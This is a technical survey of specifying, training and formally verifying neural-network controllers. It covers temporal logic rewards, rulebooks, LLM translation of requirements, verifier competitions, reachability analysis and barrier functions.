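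Rewards for whole rounds are rare, so learning is slow. Because the automaton is fully known, Voloshin and colleagues replay each move as if the automaton had been in any of its other states, so one trip to the dock teaches the robot about several stages of the task. *About Time* (2025) applies the same idea to reward machines with deadlines, replaying moves with different timings. On simulated taxi and frozen-lake tasks, this raised returns significantly and shortened the time the agents took.

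Discounting rewards can also lead a learner to the wrong policy. Learners usually multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that the sum stays finite. Voloshin and colleagues give an example with two options. Option A always succeeds, and the automaton then reaches a marked state every second step. Option B succeeds only with some probability, say 60%, and the automaton then reaches a marked state at every step; otherwise the robot is stuck for good. With γ = 0.99, A is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50 and B is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. The learner therefore picks B, even though it fails 40% of the time.

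Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies γ only when the automaton is in a marked state, so the time between visits doesn't reduce the value. A then has a value of 100, and B still has a value of 60. Multiplied by 1 − γ, these become 1 and 0.6, the exact probabilities that each option meets the formula.

Other methods skip the automaton and use the STL robustness value as the reward, or as a signal that steers a generative model towards better trajectories. Manganaris and colleagues list real uses of these methods in robotic manipulation and in navigation with a four-legged robot. All of these methods use the formula to shape training, but this does not guarantee that the resulting controller satisfies it. That guarantee has to come from a separate verification step or from a shield that blocks unsafe actions while the robot runs.

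### What no amount of data can settle

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its dock by two corridors. One is harmless, but in the other a loose floor plate breaks the robot with probability 0.0001 on each trip, and the robot does not know which is which. The requirement is G F dock, meaning that the robot must keep returning to the dock forever. It meets this requirement with probability 1 if it settles on the harmless corridor, but with probability 0 if it settles on the other, because it eventually breaks. After 10,000 trips through the bad corridor, there is still a 37% chance that nothing has happened, in which case the robot can only guess which corridor is harmless.

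Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. They require an algorithm to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best one, using an amount of data that depends only on ε, δ and the size of the environment. In their pair of environments, a learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples, where p is the probability of the rare event. For δ = 0.05, that is about 23,000 trips when p = 0.0001 and 2.3 million when p = 0.000001. Because the learner does not know p, no number of trips fixed in advance is enough.

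The theorem covers every LTL formula except the finitary ones, which can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Neither "eventually reach the goal" nor "always d > 0" is finitary, so the result rules out a guarantee even for a very simple safety requirement. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on their example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed for reliable success rose steeply as p fell.

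One solution is to put a time limit in the formula. Suppose the robot must reach the dock 48 times in a shift. Even in the bad corridor, it fails in only 0.5% of shifts, so choosing the wrong corridor barely lowers its chance of success, and a moderate amount of data is enough. But the limit has to match how long people will rely on the robot. At 48 trips a day, a robot using the bad corridor would make about 175,000 trips in ten years and would almost certainly break.

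Eventual discounting is a weaker reply. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy their method aims for has a probability of meeting the requirement within 2 log(1/γ) × O of the best possible, where O is the largest average number of marked states that any policy visits in its failing runs. In the bad corridor, a robot makes about 10,000 trips before it breaks, so with γ = 0.99 the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The method would score that corridor at about 0.99, though the true probability of meeting the requirement there is 0. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take γ = 0.999995, and choosing that value requires knowing O. The bound does not contradict the theorem, because it concerns the policy that is best under the new objective, which a learner with finite data may not find.

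For physical machines, the most useful reply is prior knowledge of the environment. Yang and colleagues note that a guarantee becomes possible given a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, which data alone cannot supply. For example, an engineer who knows that a floor plate, if loose at all, breaks at least one robot in 10,000 can stop testing after a definite number of trips.

### When the rules conflict

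All of this assumes that someone has the right formula. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found a conflict in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One suggests leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked beside such a line and both vehicles are 1.8 m wide, the lane must be at least 4.6 m wide to satisfy both rules. In a narrower lane, a synthesis tool given both rules and "eventually get past" correctly returns no controller, but the car still has to do something.

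Designers usually combine goals by giving each one a weight and adding up the scores. In *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, an Iowa State University article about the work, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn objects that this makes safety one more factor to trade away, and that a single total doesn't show why the machine chose as it did. Another approach divides goals into hard and soft constraints, but it gives no guidance when the car cannot satisfy a hard one.

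Rulebooks rank the rules instead. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), from the self-driving company nuTonomy, introduced them. A rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. The score for a speed limit can be the time spent above it. The score for harm can be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision can still lower its score by slowing down. One rule may outrank another, tie with it, or be incomparable with it. An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks worse than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less than y does.

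Censi and colleagues consider a scene much like the Singapore one. The car can wait behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside its lane, cross the line a little, or cross it widely. They rank "do not get stuck" highest, then "keep your distance" and "stay in lane" without ranking those two against each other, and path length last. Under this ranking, waiting is the worst choice, and crossing a little is better than crossing widely. The rulebook leaves open whether squeezing past is better than crossing the line. A manufacturer can settle that by ranking either distance or lane above the other, and a theorem guarantees that adding such a ranking never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore set the top of the ranking and let companies fill in the rest.

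Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli (2026) showed that the rulebook framework for robot control includes planning from temporal logic and planning by optimisation as special cases. They also gave algorithms that compute plans from a rulebook.

When outcomes are uncertain, strict ranking can let a tiny difference in risk under one rule override every rule below it. If avoiding collisions ranks highest, a merge with a collision risk of 1.0 in ten million is preferred to one with a risk of 1.1 in ten million, however long the car then blocks the ramp. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) therefore gives each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The measure may be the average violation, the worst case, or the average over, say, the worst 10% of outcomes. Choices below a rule's threshold count as equal under that rule, and lower-ranked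 rules decide between them. With a collision threshold of one in a million, both merges count as equally safe, so the choice can depend on the headway rule.

Finding the best policy under such a rulebook is hard when the risk comes from a simulator rather than a formula. The algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) covers the possible policy settings with boxes and measures the risk at the centre of each. It relies on a known limit on how fast the risk can change between settings. If the risk at the centre is 0.05 and can change by at most 0.02 within the box, no setting in the box has a risk below 0.03. If another policy has already achieved 0.02, the algorithm discards the box. It then splits the remaining boxes and repeats the process, and it can stop at any time with a bound on how far its answer is from the best. Wongpiromsarn applied it to a simulated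 highway merge with rules on collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort. The method's weak point is that an engineer would have to establish the limit on changes in risk for a whole traffic simulator.

A ranking makes value judgements explicit, but those judgements can still be wrong. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the object. That seems sensible in this case, but the same ranking would make a car accept a severe crash that is someone else's fault to avoid a minor one that is its own fault.

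### Learning requirements from examples and from plain language

Instead of writing requirements by hand, engineers can try to extract them from recorded behaviour. A program might take the pattern "always d ≥ c" and choose the largest c that every recorded drive satisfies. But many formulas fit the same data. If careful drivers never came closer than 3.5 m, "always d ≥ 3.5" fits, but so does "always d ≥ 1", and engineers cannot tell from the recordings which the drivers had in mind. Censi and colleagues learn only parameters such as the preferred clearance and keep the safety rules above them in the ranking, so that bad data cannot override safety. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have tested most policies trained on learned requirements only in very simple environments, with a few recent tests in simulated locomotion and driving.

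Language models can also translate English into LTL. To test this, Bayat and colleagues generated 1,475 formulas at random, turned each into an English sentence by fixed rules, and had three language models rephrase it, which gave 5,900 pairs. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% correctly without examples and 69% with a few, while GPT-5.5 translated 63% and 67% correctly. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex but depended little on sentence length. When the sentences were instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48% correctly.

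These figures probably understate how models would do on ordinary requirements, because random formulas are stranger than the ones engineers write. Some of the English paraphrases were also faulty. After inspecting those that every model had failed on, the researchers rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten points. But simple tests can overstate a model's ability. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), a benchmark, contains only 43 formula patterns, and Bayat and colleagues note that it reports accuracies of 95% to 100% when placeholders stand in for real-world terms.

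Matching words to the right propositions is harder. The tests in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) required models to use propositions from a given context. GPT-4o got 8% right without examples and 15% with five. Its main error was using names that the context did not define. A specialised system got 28% right. GPT-4o is an old model, but the drop from abstract to robot-specific sentences in Bayat and colleagues' results suggests that newer models still have this difficulty.

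A wrong formula often looks right. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models often reversed the "if ... then" in one requirement. For a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while others listen, they often left out either the talker or the listeners. Reversing the "if ... then" in the school-bus rule would turn G(bus → stopped) into G(stopped → bus), which forbids the car to stop anywhere except at a flashing bus. A synthesis tool would accept this formula, and a verifier could prove that a car that never stops, even for a flashing bus, complies with it.

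Bayat and colleagues guard against this by using fixed rules, not a language model, to turn the formula back into English. The user must confirm the sentence before the tool computes a controller. For the reversed rule, the user would read something like "always, if the car is stopped, then it is at a flashing bus", which most people would reject. Formulas with several nested "until"s produce sentences that are much harder to follow, and models get those formulas wrong most often. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how often users catch the errors.

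## How can a neural network controller be verified?

A controller trained to satisfy a formula may still violate it, so engineers have to check the finished network. They can check the network alone, to see whether it gives an acceptable output for every input in some set, or check the closed loop, to see whether the car or drone stays safe while the network steers it. When checking the network alone, tools can now handle some networks with more than a hundred million weights, though usually only for tiny ranges of inputs. In a closed loop, they still fail on some controllers with a few hundred units.

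### Why the problem is hard

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the check in the standard form F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, which gives a range for each input. F is a formula that contains the network and is positive when the output is acceptable. The two-unit braking network from earlier commands max(0, 42 − d) − max(0, 36 − d) at distance d. To check that it never commands more than 6.1 m/s² between 30 m and 50 m, an engineer sets F(d) = 6.1 − command and uses the box 30 ≤ d ≤ 50.

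A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. If we fix which units are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly check whether F can fall to zero or below. The difficulty is that the number of combinations doubles with each unit, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as solving logic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. To see why, suppose a puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". We give a network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the only combination that breaks this condition, and 0 for every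 other combination of zeros and ones. The expression max(0, a) − 2 max(0, a − 0.5) is 0 when a is 0 or 1, and positive in between. If the network adds up such terms for all the conditions and variables, its output is 0 when the inputs solve the puzzle and positive otherwise. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays positive could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

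Real controllers are usually much easier to verify than the worst case. Over a small box of inputs, many units stay on or stay off throughout, so a tool does not need to consider both cases for them.

### Bounds and splitting

Most verifiers use bounds, which are limits that the output cannot go beyond. The simplest are interval bounds, which track only the range of each unit. For example, a network might compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. The output equals |x|, so it never exceeds 1. Each of the two units ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 on their sum. This bound is sound but loose, because the two units never reach 1 for the same x.

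*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a whole layer with weights W and constants b. If the inputs have centre μ and radius r, the outputs have centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then applies to both ends of each range. Using absolute values ignores any cancellation between units, so the ranges can be wider than necessary, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. But the calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

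Linear bounds are tighter because they record how each unit depends on the input. If a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (−x + 1)/2. When we add these, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1.

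Linear bounds can also be too loose. For the braking network between 30 m and 50 m, the input to the first unit ranges from −8 to 12, so its output is at most 0.6(50 − d). The second unit's output is at least α(36 − d). The tightest bound on the command, given by α = 0.6, is 8.4 m/s². The check is therefore inconclusive, even though the true maximum is 6 m/s².

Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the box and bounding each part separately. Suppose we split at 40 m. From 30 m to 40 m, the first unit is always on and equals 42 − d, and with α = 1 the second is at least 36 − d, so the command is at most 6. From 40 m to 50 m, the second unit is always off and the first is at most 2. Together, these bounds prove the requirement. Splitting also makes interval bounds work in the earlier example, because on either side of x = 0 one of the two units is off and the other is at most 1.

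The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues develop, does this on a large scale. It chooses slopes such as α automatically, discards the boxes it has proved, and splits the rest, handling tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if time runs out. Splitting the inputs works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of five input ranges gives only 32 boxes, but halving all 3,072 input ranges of a small colour image would give 2³⁰⁷². For larger networks, tools usually split on whether a given unit is on or off.

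### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The existing version looked up its advice in tables of about 2 GB. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) puts the neural network version at about 3 MB. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists the five possible outputs: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

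Katz and colleagues checked these networks with Reluplex, an extension of the simplex method for linear programming. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs do not resolve them. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, for example, that a network always gives "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

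Some of these proofs took days, and some never finished. The same queries are now part of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. The requirement held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The failures show that a network trained to imitate a trusted table does not necessarily have the table's properties.

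Much of the improvement comes from splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the competition, computes linear bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN but never splits. It proved only 54 of the 139 requirements that hold.

### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition had 13 tools, and its main track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks. Organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. Each benchmark then contributed up to 100 points to a tool's total, however many queries it had.

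| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Queries settled (of 3,373) | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 | 14 |

Vibecheck, which placed second, is largely the work of an AI coding agent. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. In the main track, it settled only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which several research groups have developed over years.

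The largest network was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about it. But network size is a poor measure of how useful a proof is, because the sets of inputs are often extremely small. In a benchmark with vision transformers, another type of image classifier, each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness. Even then, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 queries, on networks with fewer than 80,000 weights. A benchmark for indoor robots tested whether a classifier keeps its answer when, for example, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

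Larger input changes gave worse results for networks that recognise traffic signs, where each pixel value could shift by up to 15 units. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, and no tool proved any of the other nine. The most accurate of these networks recognised 96% of German signs correctly in an ordinary test.

Small boxes around an image, which let each pixel vary independently within a small range, also poorly represent how images change on a road. Rain, for example, changes thousands of pixels by large amounts and in a pattern. One benchmark instead uses a second network to generate a realistic change, the slant of handwritten digits, and lets the verifier vary that network's settings. Six tools settled all of the benchmark's 72 queries. The value of such a proof depends on how realistic the second network's changes are.

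### Wrong answers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and several gave wrong answers. The table counts two kinds of error together. An engineer can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. It is far more dangerous for a tool to declare a false requirement proved, because nothing looks wrong. One entry, Agate, made 955 errors, most of them caused by a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

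The scoring does not fully penalise wrong answers. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors in one benchmark, where its score fell to zero, so it lost at most 100 of 2,400 points for them. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 requirements hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers in other benchmarks, and the results do not show whether its extra proofs come from a better method for these networks or from a bug.

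There are two partial remedies for verifier errors. One is to test verifiers on queries with known answers, such as networks built from logic puzzles or networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made its only error on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. The stronger remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

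### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, because the 1 is too small to register next to 10⁸, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. The result can therefore depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the common file formats for networks leave out such details.

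Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the operations on the machine where they run, so that a network can behave well in the verifier's calculation and badly after deployment. Every verifier they tested could be misled in this way. They also argue that guaranteeing the output of a network as it runs on a real machine is computationally much harder than guaranteeing its output in exact arithmetic.

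Rounding caused trouble in the competition too. In earlier years, the judges accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted set of inputs, so they could count both a proof of a requirement and a counterexample to it as correct. In 2026, a counterexample had to lie exactly inside the set. If its output broke the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the judges did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

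For most controllers, the threat is smaller than it seems, because someone has to plant the special weights and a company that trains its own network can control who modifies it. Ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny, and an engineer can allow for them by proving a slightly stricter requirement than necessary. That works only if the engineer has a limit on the rounding error for the chip in the vehicle, which a standard verification report does not include.

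### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Certified training bounds the network's output over a box of inputs around each example and reduces the worst error that the bounds allow, whereas ordinary training reduces the error only on the example itself. For an image classifier, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the quantity to bound as the score of the right class minus the score of each other class. If the lower bound on every difference is positive, the classifier gives the right answer for every image in the box.

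According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, all recent leading methods for certified training are built on interval bounds, even though linear bounds are generally tighter. Interval bounds take so little compute that they can be calculated at every training step. Since the radius grows with |W|r, training also reduces the weights that make the bounds loose. *Position* (2025) notes that the bounds tend not to be tight without an additional term of this kind in the training objective.

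The drawback is lower accuracy. In one example from the competition, a network classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories, and each pixel value may change by up to 2/255. The network labels 83.5% of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0%, meaning that the label is correct and provably stays the same for every permitted change. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

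The gap between 83.5% and 66.0% has two causes. For 6.6% of the images, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer. For at least another 10.9%, the network's correct answer really can change within the box. A wider version of the network shows how much the time limit matters:

| Network (changes up to 2/255) | Correct on test images | Certified | No answer in 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
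| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate but has a lower certified score. If every undecided image turned out to be safe, the wider network would score 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but this cannot be proved within the time limit. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks ran out of time, using almost 35 days of computing in total.

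### From the network to the closed loop

A proof about the network alone does not show that the vehicle is safe. The network may give an acceptable braking command at each distance, and the vehicle may still brake too late. To check the closed loop, a tool computes the set of states the system can reach (the reachable set) one step at a time. It takes the set of possible starting states, bounds the network's output over that set, and uses the dynamics to find every state the system can be in when the controller next acts. Those states become the starting set for the next step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between linear bounds for the network and a set calculation for the physics, holding the command constant between controller updates. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for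 the period covered.

The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess accumulates. Suppose a car follows another, and at each step its controller removes half of any error in the gap, so new error = error − 0.5 × error. If the error starts between −1 m and 1 m, one step shrinks it to between −0.5 m and 0.5 m. A tool that uses plain intervals subtracts the correction's range, −0.5 to 0.5, from the error's range, −1 to 1, as if the two were unrelated, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated error could be as large as 58 m, while the true error is at most a millimetre.

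Tools therefore store sets in forms that keep the connection between the state and the command, commonly Taylor models (polynomials with an error margin) or polynomial zonotopes (sets described by polynomials in a few shared variables). These remove most of the excess, but the bounds on the network still add a little at each step. This hardly matters if the loop shrinks errors quickly, but if each step multiplies the excess by 1.2, it grows about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. A larger set also makes the next bounds looser, because more ReLU units can be either on or off.

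One way to regain precision is to divide the starting set into smaller boxes and analyse each one separately. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of uncertain state variables, much as the number of cells does in controller synthesis.

### Results for closed loops in 2026

The ARCH-COMP competition tests this kind of tool every year. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most about a thousand units, 12 inputs and 6 outputs, and the report gives results without ranking the tools. Results for six of the tasks show how uneven performance is:

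| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved | no result |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 412 s | 135 s | not proved | no result |
| Navigation, robustly trained controller | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Pole on a cart | 227 s (smaller starting set) | not proved | no result | no result |
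| Spacecraft docking | not proved | no result | not proved | no result |

The cruise control task is the closest to our braking car. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 m away and then brakes at about 2 m/s². A network with five layers of 20 units controls the car behind, which must keep a distance of at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel. All four tools proved that it keeps this distance for five seconds.

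The quadrotor is a drone with 12 state variables that must climb to a height of about 1 m and stay there. Its starting position can vary by 0.4 m and its starting velocity by 0.4 m/s in every direction. CORA proved the requirement for this starting set in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach first had to divide the set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove it only when each of the six position and velocity ranges was 100 times narrower, which covers a trillionth of the original set. Simulations suggested that the controller was correct throughout the original set. A failed proof may therefore reflect the limits of the tool rather than a fault in the controller.

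The docking task remains unsolved, although its controller has just two layers of 256 units and the physics is linear. A spacecraft approaching another must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of this limit, but the starting conditions probably contribute too. At the nearest starting point, about 99 m away, the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a slight overestimate of the reachable set crosses the limit. JuliaReach proved the requirement when the starting velocities were half as large.

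In the pole-balancing task, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. That makes 500 steps, ten times as many as in the quadrotor task, and each step can add to the excess. CORA succeeded only after the range of each starting variable was cut to 40% of its original size.

The navigation task compares two ways of training the same kind of network to drive a robot around an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Researchers trained one controller with ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained the other on sets of states instead of single states, adjusting the weights to suit a whole set at once. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could not verify the ordinary controller. This is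 good evidence that training can make a small controller much easier to verify, but it comes from one task with four state variables, and Sasaki and colleagues do not report how well the two controllers drive otherwise.

Proofs also depend on how the tool models the controller's timing. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all showed that a network balancing a pendulum meets its requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as responding continuously, and in that model the same network fails the requirement. Timing alone can therefore cause the model gap.

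A counterexample does not always mean that the network is at fault. One benchmark tests networks related to ACAS Xu in a closed loop. A descending aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft above another and must stay at least 100 ft above it for ten seconds. The networks issue advice every second, and the pilot follows it with either an intermediate acceleration or the weakest one permitted. At a descent rate of 19.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirement for both accelerations. At 22.5 ft/s, they proved it for the intermediate acceleration and found a counterexample for the weakest. At 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s, they found counterexamples for both.

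The stopping formula v²/(2b), where v is the descent speed and b is the acceleration, predicts all eight results. From 22.5 ft/s, the middle acceleration of 9.4 ft/s² stops the descent within 27 ft, less than the 29 ft available, but the weakest, 8.05 ft/s², needs 31 ft. From 25.5 ft/s, even the strongest response in the benchmark needs about 30 ft, so no advice could have kept every starting position clear. The proofs are also limited because they assume that the pilot responds the same way every time.

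The tools solved essentially the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, and the clearest progress was in speed. For example, JuliaReach cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. Both years covered the same 12 benchmarks, but the number of tools fell from five in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) to four.

All these proofs also cover only a fixed time, such as five seconds for the cruise control. Excess accumulates with each step, so running the tool for longer does not work for an hour's drive. To cover a drive of any length, the engineer needs an invariant set, like the states with d > v²/(2b) for the braking car. For a learned controller, engineers usually cannot write that set down by hand, so it has to be found along with the controller.

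## How can a controller be designed together with a proof of safety?

Engineers usually obtain an invariant set from a certificate. For the braking car, they can find one with a few lines of algebra. For a drone steered by a neural network, a computer has to search for one, and researchers now often train the certificate together with the controller. So far, this joint training works for models with up to about eight state variables. Researchers have also recently begun using language models to generate certificates and even whole proofs, and the models solve most of the problems they have been tested on.

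### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V certifies that a system settles at a chosen target state. It must meet these conditions:

- V is 0 at the target.
- V is positive at every other state.
- V gets smaller at every step until the system reaches the target.

The usual example of V is a pendulum's total energy. As the pendulum swings, its distance from its lowest point repeatedly rises and falls, but friction reduces its total energy at every step.

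An engineer who has checked the last condition at every state does not need to follow any trajectory. However many steps the system has taken, it is at a state the check covered, so V falls again. Unlike the reachable sets of the previous section, which grow looser with every step, this argument loses no precision over time.

In practice a computer checks the conditions only in a box of states, which the system may leave. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-variable example, in which x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y. Because y always shrinks toward 0, and x shrinks too once y is below 1, every trajectory converges to (0, 0). The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² meets all the conditions. But from x = 1 and y = 10, x grows about 800-fold before it starts to shrink. If the engineer has checked only the box where x and y lie between −10 and 10, the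 part of that trajectory outside the box is not covered.

The remedy is to make the claim for only part of the box. V is at least ln 101, about 4.6, everywhere on the edge, so a trajectory that starts inside the box with V below 4.6 can never reach the edge, because V would have to rise. These starting states form an invariant set, and every trajectory that starts there ends at the target. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) proves the corresponding result for systems that move in discrete steps and could jump over the edge. The threshold is then the smallest value of V over all the states outside the box that one step could reach.

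### Barrier functions

A barrier function h certifies that a system never enters a forbidden state. Its conditions are:

- h is non-negative at every starting state.
- h is negative at every forbidden state.
- Whenever h is non-negative, the controller keeps it non-negative at the next step.

To reach a forbidden state, the system would have to make h negative at some step, and the last condition rules that out.

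The braking car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop from speed v, where b is its strongest braking. So the function

h = d − v²/(2b)

is the distance that would be left in front of the car if it braked fully from now on. With 50 m to the obstacle at 20 m/s and b = 6 m/s², h is 16.7 m. The distance d changes at the rate −v, and the speed changes at the rate a, the acceleration, so v²/(2b) changes at the rate va/b. Therefore

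rate of change of h = −v − va/b = −v(1 + a/b)

Under full braking a = −b, the bracket is zero and h stays constant. With any weaker braking, h falls while the car is moving. When the car's speed is 20 m/s, h falls at 10 m/s if the car brakes at 3 m/s², at 20 m/s if it coasts, and at 26.7 m/s if it accelerates at 2 m/s².

The resulting rule is that the car may do anything while h is positive and must brake fully once h reaches 0. The car 50 m away can coast for 0.83 seconds before that happens. For a controller that decides every 0.1 s, the rule synthesised earlier amounts to coasting only while h is more than 0.1v. Every state beyond the obstacle has a negative h, since h is never larger than d, which is negative there. The car can still come to rest touching the obstacle, so a real design would subtract a margin, for example h = d − 2 − v²/(2b).

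Suppose the engineer had tried h = d instead. This function is also positive at the start and negative beyond the obstacle, but it fails the last condition because brakes cannot instantly stop a car that is still moving at d = 0. The failure rules out only this candidate, since the car can still be driven safely. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that barrier conditions are typically sufficient but not necessary for nonlinear systems, so even a long search that finds no barrier function allows no conclusion about safety. Only a counterexample can show that a system is unsafe.

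Samari and colleagues explain that certificates are still attractive because they avoid dividing the states into cells. The hard part is then finding the certificate function.

### Searching among polynomials

In the classical approach, the engineer chooses the form of V, usually a polynomial, and a computer finds the coefficients. Both V and the rate at which it falls must be non-negative everywhere. This is hard to test for a general polynomial, but a sum of squares is never negative. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² equals x² + (x − y)². Sum-of-squares optimisation searches for coefficients that let both V and the rate at which it falls be written as sums of squares. This problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

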